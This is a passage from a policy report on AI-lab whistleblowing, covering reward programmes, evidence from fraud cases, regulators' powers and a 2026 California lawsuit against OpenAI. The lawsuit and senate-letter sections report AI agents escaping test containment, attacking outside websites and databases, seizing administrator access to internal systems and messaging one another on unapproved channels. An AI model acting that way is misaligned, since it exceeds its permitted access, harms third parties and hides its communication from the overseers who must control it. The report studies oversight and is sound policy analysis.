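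Unprompted investigations also make it harder to single out one person. Suppose managers think there is a 30% chance that anyone on the team would report, and would be 80% sure it was the team member they most suspect if they knew someone had. Under the second policy, they can be only 46% sure that an investigation began with a report (0.24 ÷ 0.52), so their suspicion of her falls to 80% of that, or about 37%. This works only if unprompted investigations look like those that follow a report. If investigators ask for a particular log after a report but use a general questionnaire on routine visits, managers will notice the difference.

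The model assumes that investigators find any danger there is. If they often miss it, the manager has less to fear from them and the authority has to investigate more often. The model also assumes that the manager will carry out a threat even when doing so hurts the manager too. That is plausible if the manager deals with many teams and wants to be feared, but less so if the three people are the only ones who understand an important system.

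Another weakness of the first policy in the example is that no one wants to be the first to report. Once one member has done so, the investigation is certain and the other two lose nothing by joining in. To remedy this, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed in *Information Escrows* (2012) that a trusted third party hold each report and release it only when someone else files a matching one. The nonprofit Callisto has used this method for reports of sexual assault. On a team of three, a second person may never come forward, and an urgent warning could sit unread while the first person waits.

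Evidence from outside AI suggests that people respond to this kind of cover. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by telephone. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so no recorded complaint proved that the worker had made one. Reports of physical and sexual harassment rose to nearly four times their level under ordinary questioning. Leaving out the worker's team made no significant difference. These workers were answering an interviewer's questions about harassment, while an AI researcher has to volunteer a technical warning, so the effect on safety reports could be much smaller.

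## What whistleblowing has achieved in other industries, and whether to pay for it

Protection from retaliation reduces what an employee loses by reporting. Some US agencies also pay people whose reports lead to a fine. Most of the evidence on what reports achieve and whether payment helps comes from fraud cases, because fraud leaves records and settlements that researchers can count.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

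Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed weak cases, including suits that courts dismissed and most that settled for under $3 million. For each case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed the fraud. By this test, the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal exposed the fraud at Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who usually gets the credit.

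Boards or managers revealed some of the frauds themselves. Outsiders and employees exposed the other 152, and these were the main groups responsible:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who bet that a share price will fall) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration | 13% |
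| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms that sue companies | 3% |

Employees exposed more frauds than any other group, and more than twice as many as the SEC. Dyck and colleagues think this is partly because employees come across the evidence at work, while the SEC has to search for it. Auditors also see inside information but have little incentive to reveal it. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with around 15% when someone else exposed it.

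The employees' share was 41% in health care and 14% in other industries. Health care companies get much of their revenue from the government, and the False Claims Act lets a person who reveals fraud against the government collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues allowed for how heavily an industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. But the whole sample contains only 27 employee whistleblowers, so the health care figure must come from fewer than ten of them.

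Legal protection had no visible effect. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened it, the employees' share of cases fell from 18% to 13%. Much of this drop occurred because auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, which reduced everyone else's. Excluding auditors, the employees' share fell only from about 19% to 17%. The data also end two years after the law passed, when many employees may not yet have heard of it.

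### What happens to companies after a report

Companies seem to behave better after an employee reports them. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) found that reported companies misreported less and avoided tax less aggressively than similar companies for at least two years after the year of the allegation. Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference* describes the sample as 317 large listed companies. Each had faced a retaliation complaint between 2003 and 2010 at the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which also handles complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley.

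Whistleblowers may also help the authorities win cases. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found that whistleblower involvement was associated with larger fines and longer prison sentences for executives. This is a correlation, though, and may arise because employees are more willing to report the worst frauds, which would have drawn heavy penalties anyway.

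The largest estimate of money saved is for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) examined four groups of successful False Claims Act suits, each about a particular kind of overbilling. Leder-Luis estimated what Medicare would have spent without the suits by using similar treatments that the suits did not affect as a comparison. The companies paid $1.9 billion in settlements, and Medicare saved about $18.9 billion in the five years after the suits began, net of extra spending on substitute treatments.

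Leder-Luis estimates that the federal government spent less than $108.5 million on whistleblowers' suits in 2018, a year in which they recovered $2.1 billion. But the cases in the study were among the largest successful ones, and the ratio of savings to settlements varied widely between the four groups, so the study doesn't show what a typical report saves.

Berger and Lee's *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* covers companies whether or not anyone had reported them. When the SEC's reward programme began in 2011, some companies already faced similar state laws because state pension funds owned their shares. Among companies facing rewards for the first time, the estimated probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% relative to the first group. The estimate is based on an index of warning signs in company accounts, not on direct observation of fraud.

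### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

These studies reveal little about the people who report. Beri and Baker (2026) tried to find out more in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, to help governments design a programme for AI. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. About a fifth concerned safety violations, and slightly more concerned fraud.

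For each case they spent between 90 minutes and three hours reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and tried to fill in 58 items of information. Some items were missing, so many results are ranges. Unclear cases count as "no" in the lower figure and as "yes" in the higher one.

| | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | at least 90% |
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
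| Last report went outside | at least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unfairly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Had a moral motive | at least 87% |
| Had a grudge | at least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Beri and Baker found that in 40% to 83% of cases, whistleblowers doubted that anyone would act on their report, about as often as they feared retaliation. This matches the older survey of federal employees, most of whom listed whether reporting would get something done among their main considerations. At least two-thirds of the organisations in Beri and Baker's cases had been the subject of an earlier whistleblower case.

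Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small and favours famous cases in which the report succeeded. An employee whose manager fixes the problem at once will rarely become famous, so the sample overrepresents people who eventually reported externally. Anonymous whistleblowers are also less likely to appear in it. The finding that whistleblowers move from internal to external reports is more reliable, because studies without this bias have found it too.

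The rate of moral motives may be high because whistleblowers like to describe themselves that way. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case and considering what colleagues who kept quiet stood to gain or lose. Even so, newspaper profiles are weak evidence of private motives, and people can have more than one motive.

Other samples suggest that retaliation is at least as common. Dyck and colleagues found that 82% of the named employees in their fraud cases had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. These figures come largely from the whistleblowers' own accounts, which employers often dispute. OpenAI, for example, disputes the accounts of the three researchers it dismissed in 2026.

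### How reward programmes work

The False Claims Act lets a whistleblower sue a company on the government's behalf. The government can recover up to three times the money it lost, and it may join the case with its own lawyers. According to Leder-Luis, the whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of a settlement if the government joins and 25% to 30% if it does not.

Whistleblowers who report to the SEC leave the case to the agency. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a person who voluntarily provides original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions over $1 million can qualify for a reward of 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects. In the 2025 fiscal year, the agency awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, an average of about $1.25 million each.

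The percentage depends partly on how the whistleblower behaved. Reporting inside the company first can raise it, while taking part in the fraud or waiting too long to report can lower it. The SEC reduced eight awards in 2025 for unreasonable delay. A valuable report can also earn nothing. One whistleblower identified key witnesses and saved investigators a lot of time, but received no payment because the SEC had not collected any money.

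Rewards therefore depend on how much an agency fines companies. Awards more than doubled in the 2026 fiscal year (Smoak, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, 2026). In the same year, the money the SEC obtained from its cases fell to about $1.1 billion (WilmerHale, *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One*, 2026). If that decline continues, less money will be available for later whistleblowers.

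### How large a reward should be

The economist Yehonatan Givati has worked out that the smallest effective reward depends on what the company gains by breaking the law compared with the fine, what the whistleblower personally loses, and how likely a report is to succeed. *Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati, 2017) summarizes this work.

Suppose a company would gain $20 million by breaking a rule, the fine is $100 million, and a true report has a 50% chance of leading to that fine. A company that cares only about money will obey if the chance of a report is above 40%, because at 40% the expected fine (0.4 × 0.5 × $100 million) equals the $20 million gain.

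Suppose also that one employee knows about the violation, and that reporting it could cost her anything from nothing to $10 million, with every amount equally likely. She will report if half the reward is more than her loss. For a 40% chance that she reports, half the reward must be $4 million, so the full reward is $8 million.

If the fine is only $50 million, the chance of a report has to be 80%, and the reward has to rise to $16 million, from 8% of the fine to 32%. Givati points out the surprising result that reports of less serious violations may need larger rewards, because the law punishes those violations less.

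But the reward must stay below the fine. If a company paid a $10 million fine and the whistleblower received $12 million, the two could plan the violation together and share the $2 million profit. Because of this limit, a small fine cannot fund a reward large enough to compensate someone who loses a lot by reporting.

*A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) concludes that rewards are a better way to find violations than hiring investigators when the risk of false reports is small. The best reward does not always rise with the whistleblower's personal loss, presumably because other methods eventually become cheaper.

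### Objections to paying

Paying whistleblowers could encourage people to invent or exaggerate violations. The best test of this is *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), a study of more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits. Three federal appeals court decisions had increased what whistleblowers could expect to earn, but only in those courts' own regions. Dey and colleagues compared suits in those regions with suits elsewhere, before and after the decisions.

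Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more suits where the rewards had increased. The Justice Department's investigations became 36.5% longer, and the share of suits that settled rose by 3%. This suggests that most of the additional suits weren't worthless, because the department would have rejected worthless suits quickly and a smaller share would have settled. Dyck and colleagues similarly found that weak shareholder suits made up a smaller share of the total in health care, where rewards were available, than in other industries.

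Rewards still attract many failed claims. In a 2019 draft, Dey and colleagues reported that only 30% of the suits settled. The SEC can ban people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, and it banned five in 2025. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports that lead to punishment matters most. A company that expects fines whether or not it obeys the law has less reason to obey it.

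Another objection is that payment may weaken, or "crowd out", the moral motives that nearly all of the 30 well-known whistleblowers seemed to have. An employee who would have reported out of conscience might hesitate if colleagues would think she did it for money. Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report but that the evidence on crowding out is mixed. They also cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers who had filed False Claims Act suits and whose top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism, although they stood to receive a share of the recovery. The study shows that moral and financial motives can coexist, but it doesn't show how many people stay silent because a reward makes reporting look greedy.

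Companies also fear that rewards encourage employees to bypass internal channels. Dey and colleagues found no fall in the share of whistleblowers who had first reported internally. But they could not see problems that companies fixed without a lawsuit, so they could not measure the effect on all internal reports. *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* uses a model to suggest that most employees stop reporting internally once the reward exceeds a certain amount, because they would collect nothing if the company corrected itself.

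Very large rewards could be especially harmful at an AI company. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model in which a manager finds a safety flaw and decides whether to tell an employee who could fix or report it. Managers in the model share the information when the reward for reporting is moderate, but have more reason to withhold it when the reward is very large. Safety researchers need to see test results from other teams, so a reward that made managers secretive could leave a flaw unreported and unfixed.

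### What a reward would be worth to an AI researcher

If whistleblowers are paid a share of any fine, an employee who correctly warns the government about a dangerous release could receive nothing, because the release may break no law. Bullock and Arnold think a penalty is highly uncertain even when the company publicly misrepresents its safety tests. If the company reports the results honestly, a penalty is even less likely.

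SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per breach but includes no reward programme. If California paid the same percentages as the SEC, a whistleblower would receive between $100,000 and $300,000 from the largest possible fine for one breach. Under the SEC's own rules, the whistleblower would receive nothing, because the sanctions have to exceed $1 million.

Gitau and colleagues cite median pay of $557,000 for an Anthropic engineer. If half of that is equity, a reward of $300,000 would replace about one year's equity. The table shows how large a fine would have to be for a reward to replace this amount and two larger ones.

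| What the employee might give up | Fine needed if the reward is 30% | Fine needed if the reward is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One year's equity for a median Anthropic engineer, about $279,000 | $0.9 million | $2.8 million |
| The equity Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose at OpenAI, about $1.7 million | $5.7 million | $17 million |
| A $100 million signing bonus | $333 million | $1 billion |

The last row uses a figure from Sam Altman, who said that Meta had offered bonuses of that size to several of his staff. Few employees will receive such an offer. The table also assumes that the report is certain to succeed. If it has a 50% chance, the fines have to be twice as large.

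The comparison may overstate what a whistleblower loses, since she might keep her job or win compensation in court. Kokotajlo kept his vested equity in the end. Dey and colleagues found smaller losses than earlier research suggested. Using whistleblowers' neighbourhoods to estimate their incomes, they found that whistleblowers earned up to 8.6%, or about $6,500 a year, less than similar colleagues. The average expected reward of $140,000 would cover more than 20 years of that loss. But an engineer earning $557,000 would lose about $48,000 a year at the same rate, and the reward would cover only about three years.

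An employee who suffers no retaliation can still lose money by reporting. If she owns $5 million of the company's shares and news of an investigation lowers their price by 6%, she loses $300,000, as much as the largest reward in the SB 53 example.

Whistleblowers could receive more under securities law. If an AI company deceived its investors about safety and paid the SEC $35 million, the amount Activision Blizzard paid in 2023, a whistleblower could receive between $3.5 million and $10.5 million. A developer that lied about its safety tests to get paid by a federal agency might also face a False Claims Act suit. Employees would have a strong financial reason to report that a company had misled investors or the government, but almost none to report a greater danger that it had disclosed honestly.

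Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a higher percentage of fines than the SEC does, unless the fines are very large. A higher percentage would help little under SB 53, because even an entire $1 million fine is less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. California would have to raise the fines or pay rewards from another source. Beri and Baker suggest introducing a reward programme gradually, because companies that face very high fines and rewards may resist other regulation, including audits.

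### Which findings apply to warnings about AI

Employees of AI companies come across evidence through their work, as the employees who exposed fraud did. There is also some evidence that tips help with physical safety. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) reports that tips trigger about 22% of OSHA's inspections. An inspector can go to a factory and check whether a machine has the guard that a rule requires.

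Some reports about AI companies are similar to reports of fraud. An employee might say that her company skipped a test its framework requires, or published a false result. An investigator can check this against the company's records, and a court can fine the company. The evidence from fraud gives good reason to expect that rewards would bring in more reports of this kind, and that some companies would obey the rules for fear of being reported.

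A forecast is much harder to reward. Suppose 20 employees each warn, correctly, that a different release has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. On average, one release causes a disaster and the other 19 warnings look like false alarms. A programme that paid only after harm would reward one of the 20 employees, too late to prevent the disaster. A programme that paid for every alarming forecast would attract many bad ones, and that is the situation in which rewards are least justified under Givati's model.

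The estimates of money saved do not apply to AI either. Leder-Luis could measure deterrence because Medicare kept records of what it paid before and after each suit, and no comparable record exists of AI disasters that a report prevented. Speed also matters more for AI, because a fine cannot undo the release of a dangerous model's weights, whereas Medicare could still recover money from companies that had overbilled it years earlier. In the three settled False Claims Act cases in Dyck and colleagues' sample, the whistleblower waited between five and ten years to be paid.

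A government could still pay for useful warnings without tying the payment to a fine. It might offer a fixed sum once technical staff confirm that an employee disclosed a real and serious test result that the company had withheld. They could confirm this without waiting for a disaster to prove the employee right. The payment would have to be modest enough that managers kept sharing results with employees, and it would probably not match a senior researcher's equity. It could cover a lawyer and some months without work, which may be enough for someone who already wants to report for moral reasons.

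## What regulators and legislators can do with a report

Even when the law protects or pays a whistleblower, an official still has to read her report, find out whether it is true and use a legal power to act on it. No American body can now do all of this for a report about a dangerous AI model. California's attorney general can demand a developer's records but employs mainly lawyers, and the federal government's AI testing centre, which has people who would understand the records, has no right to demand them.

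### From the hotline to a court order

Suppose a safety tester tells the California Attorney General's office that her company skipped a cyberattack test required by its published framework and will release the model in three weeks. Her report arrives on a hotline that takes complaints about lawbreaking by any employer. State law requires the office to refer reports to the responsible government body and to keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. The attorney general enforces SB 53, so this report should stay with the office, as long as the first person to read it recognises what it is about.

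An official then has to decide how urgent the report is, a step known as triage. A report about a model due for release in three weeks should go ahead of one about a model the company has already withdrawn, but the official can only know this if the employee has given the release date.

Investigators can start to verify the report without alerting the company. They can check that the company committed to the test in its framework, read what it has published about the model and ask the tester who else knows. A claim that a test was skipped is fairly easy to check because investigators only need to find out whether results exist. If the tester had reported that the company ran the test and misjudged the danger, the office would need experts and probably access to the model.

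The office can then tell the company to preserve its documents, and serve a subpoena for them. If the company objects that the subpoena is too broad or covers privileged legal advice, the office has to ask a judge to enforce it. The tester's information probably saves the most time here, because it lets the office demand the results of one named test. A judge can rule on that quickly, whereas lawyers can argue for months over a demand for every document about safety.

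If the tester was right, the attorney general can sue for a fine of up to $1 million under SB 53, but a fine will not stop the release. To stop it, the office has to ask a court for a temporary order and persuade the judge with whatever evidence it has collected in three weeks.

The amount of evidence an authority should need before ordering a delay depends partly on how long the delay would last. Suppose a two-week delay would cost $50 million, a disaster would do $5 billion of harm, and the delay would have a 60% chance of preventing the disaster. The order is worth making if the chance of a disaster is above about 1.7% (50 ÷ (0.6 × 5,000)). If the delay lasted a year and cost $2 billion, the chance would have to be above about 67%. An authority that can get short orders can therefore act on a credible report and use the time to find out whether a longer order is justified.

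### Why most tips lead nowhere

The SEC has the most experience sorting large numbers of tips. In fiscal year 2024, it received about 24,980 whistleblower tips and gave awards to 47 people, or roughly one for every 530 tips.

The ratio of one in 530 shows how rarely a tip leads to a payment, and the share of true tips could be many times higher. Two people sent in more than 14,000 of the tips, and without theirs the ratio is about one in 230. Most of the people who received awards in 2024 had reported years earlier, because the SEC has to investigate, win the case and collect the money before it pays. A true tip may also earn nothing because the violation was small, the SEC already knew of it, or the matter belonged to another agency.

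Sorting the tips is still a lot of work for the small staff in the SEC's enforcement division who read them first. If 20 people did nothing else for 230 days a year, each would have to sort more than five tips a day, or one every hour and a half.

An office for AI reports would get far fewer tips, but its staff would find them harder to judge. Suppose it receives 1,000 tips a year, of which 20 describe a serious hidden danger. Each tip takes one investigator ten weeks to look into, so the office's five investigators can handle 23 a year. The table compares two groups of staff who might read the tips first. Both groups recognise 80% of the serious tips and pass them on. General staff also pass on 10% of the others by mistake, compared with 1% for technical staff. The investigators choose at random from the tips passed on to them.

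| | General staff | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Serious tips passed on | 16 | 16 |
| Other tips passed on | 98 | 10 |
| Serious share of what investigators receive | 14% | 62% |
| Serious dangers investigated in a year | 3 | 14 |

If general staff read the incoming reports, doubling the number of investigators would raise the last figure only from 3 to about 6. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a new office should hire people who understand model testing to read reports as well as to investigate them.

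SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in January 2027, of the reports the office has reviewed from covered employees. These summaries may provide the first real figures for AI.

### Who could take a report now

The table compares five bodies that might receive a report about a dangerous model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the testing centre in the US Commerce Department.

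| | Staff | Expertise | Power to compel evidence | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Thousands, few of them on AI | Law and investigation | Subpoenas, which a court can enforce | Only through a court |
| California Office of Emergency Services | A large agency with a small role in AI | Fires, floods, earthquakes | None under SB 53, apart from the reports that developers must file | None |
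| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025 | Law, policy and some model testing | Can demand documents and test models itself | Can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
| CAISI | A small technical team | Testing advanced models | None; companies cooperate by agreement | None in statute |
| SEC | Roughly 4,000 | Securities law and accounting | Subpoenas | None; it can punish deception of investors |

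The EU AI Office comes closest to having everything needed to act on an employee's report. But the Commission has been able to use its powers over general-purpose models only since August 2026, and it has no system for approving models before they go on sale. An employee who wants the Commission to prevent a release has to persuade it to act unusually quickly.

The Office of Emergency Services may not hear of many dangerous incidents, because SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly. For example, if an agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's database but nobody is hurt, the developer may not have to report it.

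CAISI has no formal power to hold back a model, but it may have informal influence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposed licensing system as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". A company that wants to stay on good terms with the government may delay a release when officials ask. An employee can't rely on this, because officials can choose not to ask, and nobody can appeal to a court to make them.

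SB 53 protects covered employees who report a qualifying danger to any federal authority, including CAISI. A tester in San Francisco could send the same report to CAISI, whose staff would understand it, and to the attorney general, who could demand the records. She should tell each office that she has also reported to the other, since neither has to pass her report on.

### California's case against OpenAI

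California has gone further than any other American authority in using these powers against an AI developer. In August 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). Bonta served the subpoena at the end of that month and sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls on 16 November.

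The lawsuit rests on two bodies of general law:

- California's unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, including misleading statements. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had removed safeguards from the models and was not following its own policies.
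- A public nuisance is something that harms the public at large, and the state can ask a court to have it removed. Governments have used this law against makers of lead paint and opioids. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

California also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked or broke into informational websites, databases of widely used code, and foreign government databases of health information. It alleges that other agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

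Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) notes that the complaint puts the number of times OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at "over 80", while the attorney general's press release has "at least 80". It is hard to judge the danger from either figure without knowing what happened each time and how many tests were run. The count might include both an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that took over a server, and 80 failures in a few hundred tests would be much more worrying than 80 in a few million.

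The state says it lacks this information because OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to withhold some records, such as the risk of revealing weaknesses that attackers could use. But a company can usually reduce such risks by giving the state the records under a confidentiality agreement.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). OpenAI did not deny in that reply that the incidents happened. If other developers have the same problem, that is a reason to investigate them too, though it could also help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry.

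No court has ruled on California's claims, but the case already shows that an authority can act without inside information and that doing so is hard. California acted because the victim, Hugging Face, had made the attack public. It got OpenAI to admit to the other incidents by asking about them, and it sued four months after Hugging Face's disclosure. The lawsuit may also produce more evidence, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

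An employee could have saved the state much of this work by telling it which of the 80 incidents were serious and where the company kept the logs. She might also have come forward in June, when agents were allegedly already misusing other people's systems. The state may have confidential sources, but the opening of its complaint relies on OpenAI's own admissions and statements and on what outsiders discovered.

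The remedy is also uncertain. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a company misled, and if that were one million people, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum, but a judge would have to decide what safe testing requires without detailed regulations to consult.

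### Jacob Coxon and Congress

Legislators heard that autumn from a different kind of insider, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 after three years of research on training models at Anthropic and OpenAI. His posts on X explaining his fears had more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

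Coxon's resignation got a quick response in Washington. Another Anthropic researcher issued a similar warning the same week, and *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (Reuters, 2026) reported that a growing number of lawmakers were calling for regulation. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted one House Democrat as saying, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed the speakers as the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, along with Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

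Coxon's best-known testimony, however, was to the New York City Council. He appeared on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to testify, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The hearing lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*.

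*AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that Coxon thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in human extinction. Coxon blamed a startup mindset of moving fast and fixing things later. Recent employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also described their companies as reckless. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified that their companies focused on safety, and some were open to the council's proposals.

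Menin asked the companies' representatives to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered that she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1% or 20%, because neither was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer had a point that neither is acceptable, but a regulator deciding which of several companies to inspect first would still need an estimate.

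According to Izaguirre, the council was considering bills that would make companies disclose more about their AI tools, require outside approval for AI systems used in the city, and give whistleblowers a share of the fines. A city can influence what it buys and what happens within its borders, but it has little power over how a company in California trains a model.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who had left OpenAI in 2024, testified on 30 September 2026 before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Senator Josh Hawley. He complained that METR had only six days on OpenAI's premises and could examine only one of several incidents. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

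Hawley's subcommittee was already investigating OpenAI. In a letter to Sam Altman, which International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) quotes, Hawley set out what he believed the company had known before the attack:

- By May 2026, OpenAI knew that its agents were using message boards it had not approved.
- On 26 June, agents found a way to gain administrator access to a system that manages the company's software, and used it to leave one another messages.
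- Between 4 and 7 July, OpenAI's leaders had the compromised server rebuilt and approved restarting the tests without understanding what the agents were doing.

These claims are more useful to an investigator than a prediction of extinction, because internal messages could confirm or refute each of them. Coxon's warning was a judgement about the whole industry, so subpoenaed documents could not settle whether he was right, and officials could not have used it to stop a particular model. It did help persuade legislators that the subject was urgent. The News International credits it with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate together on one bill. *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that members of both parties formed an AI safety caucus in November. The Hugging Face attack was in the news throughout, so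 nobody can tell how much of this was due to Coxon.

A congressional committee can make witnesses testify under oath, subpoena documents and publish what it learns, but it cannot order a company to delay a release. The majority party usually controls its subpoenas. The twenty House Democrats who questioned Altman about the dismissed researchers were in the minority, so they could not make him answer. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress in January 2027, which would give such members a better chance of getting the records. An employee who approaches Congress should find out whether her contact can issue a subpoena or persuade someone who can.

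### Boeing and the aviation regulator

A regulator with the power to stop a product can still fail if it depends on the company for its information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers in the United States. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. One of the planes crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

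In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused a program called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made the program much more powerful during development, but the FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed did not know about the change. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those staff.

The FAA had also handed much of the certification work to Boeing. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked on the agency's behalf while still on the company's payroll, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. A House committee that investigated the crashes cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents in these roles said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

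The FAA relied on these employees to report problems, but Boeing decided their pay and promotions. The arrangement had advantages, since Boeing's engineers knew the plane better than any official could, and the FAA could not have hired enough people to replace them. Air travel had also become much safer over the decades while the agency delegated more of its work. But the FAA had no independent way to notice when Boeing left something out.

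The FAA also hesitated to act on its own analysis. In December 2018, after the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months later, and the FAA grounded the MAX only after regulators in China, Europe and elsewhere had done so.

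In 2020 Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual company employees who do certification work for it and forbids their managers to interfere. AI regulators will face the same temptation to delegate, because developers employ most of the people who understand the newest models.

### How the nuclear regulator handles allegations

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can hear from workers more directly because it stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. The inspectors can walk around, read records and talk to staff. The NRC moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

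The NRC defines an allegation as a claim of wrongdoing or inadequacy in the work it regulates, whose truth nobody has yet established. Its procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. A worker tells an inspector, calls a hotline or writes to the agency. Staff record the allegation even if they doubt it.
2. A board of managers and technical specialists discusses it, normally within 30 days and much sooner if the danger is urgent. They decide whether to inspect the plant, open an investigation or ask the company to respond.
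3. The agency writes to the worker to confirm what it understood her concern to be, which gives her a chance to correct mistakes.
4. If the case takes longer than about six months, she receives an update.
5. At the end the agency tells her in writing what it found and why. If she was right, it can fine the company, order repairs or shut down the reactor.

The board's early meeting solves part of the triage problem because engineers help decide what to do with the allegation. The letter at the end explains the result to the worker, which OpenAI's internal policy does not guarantee. The weakest part of the procedure is the option of asking the company to investigate the allegation. This saves inspectors' time but can reveal who complained, so the board has to consider the worker's objections and the risk to her.

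Much of the programme's present form is a response to the NRC's failure at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer there, found that the plant was moving hot fuel into its cooling pool sooner than its licence allowed. He pressed his managers for years before he went to the NRC, whose own staff turned out to have known about the practice and tolerated it. After *Time* magazine put Galatis on its cover in 1996, the NRC required all three reactors to stay closed until it was satisfied that they were safe. It also ordered the owner to pay for an outside monitor of how it treated employees who raised concerns. Two of the reactors reopened more than two years later, and the third closed permanently.

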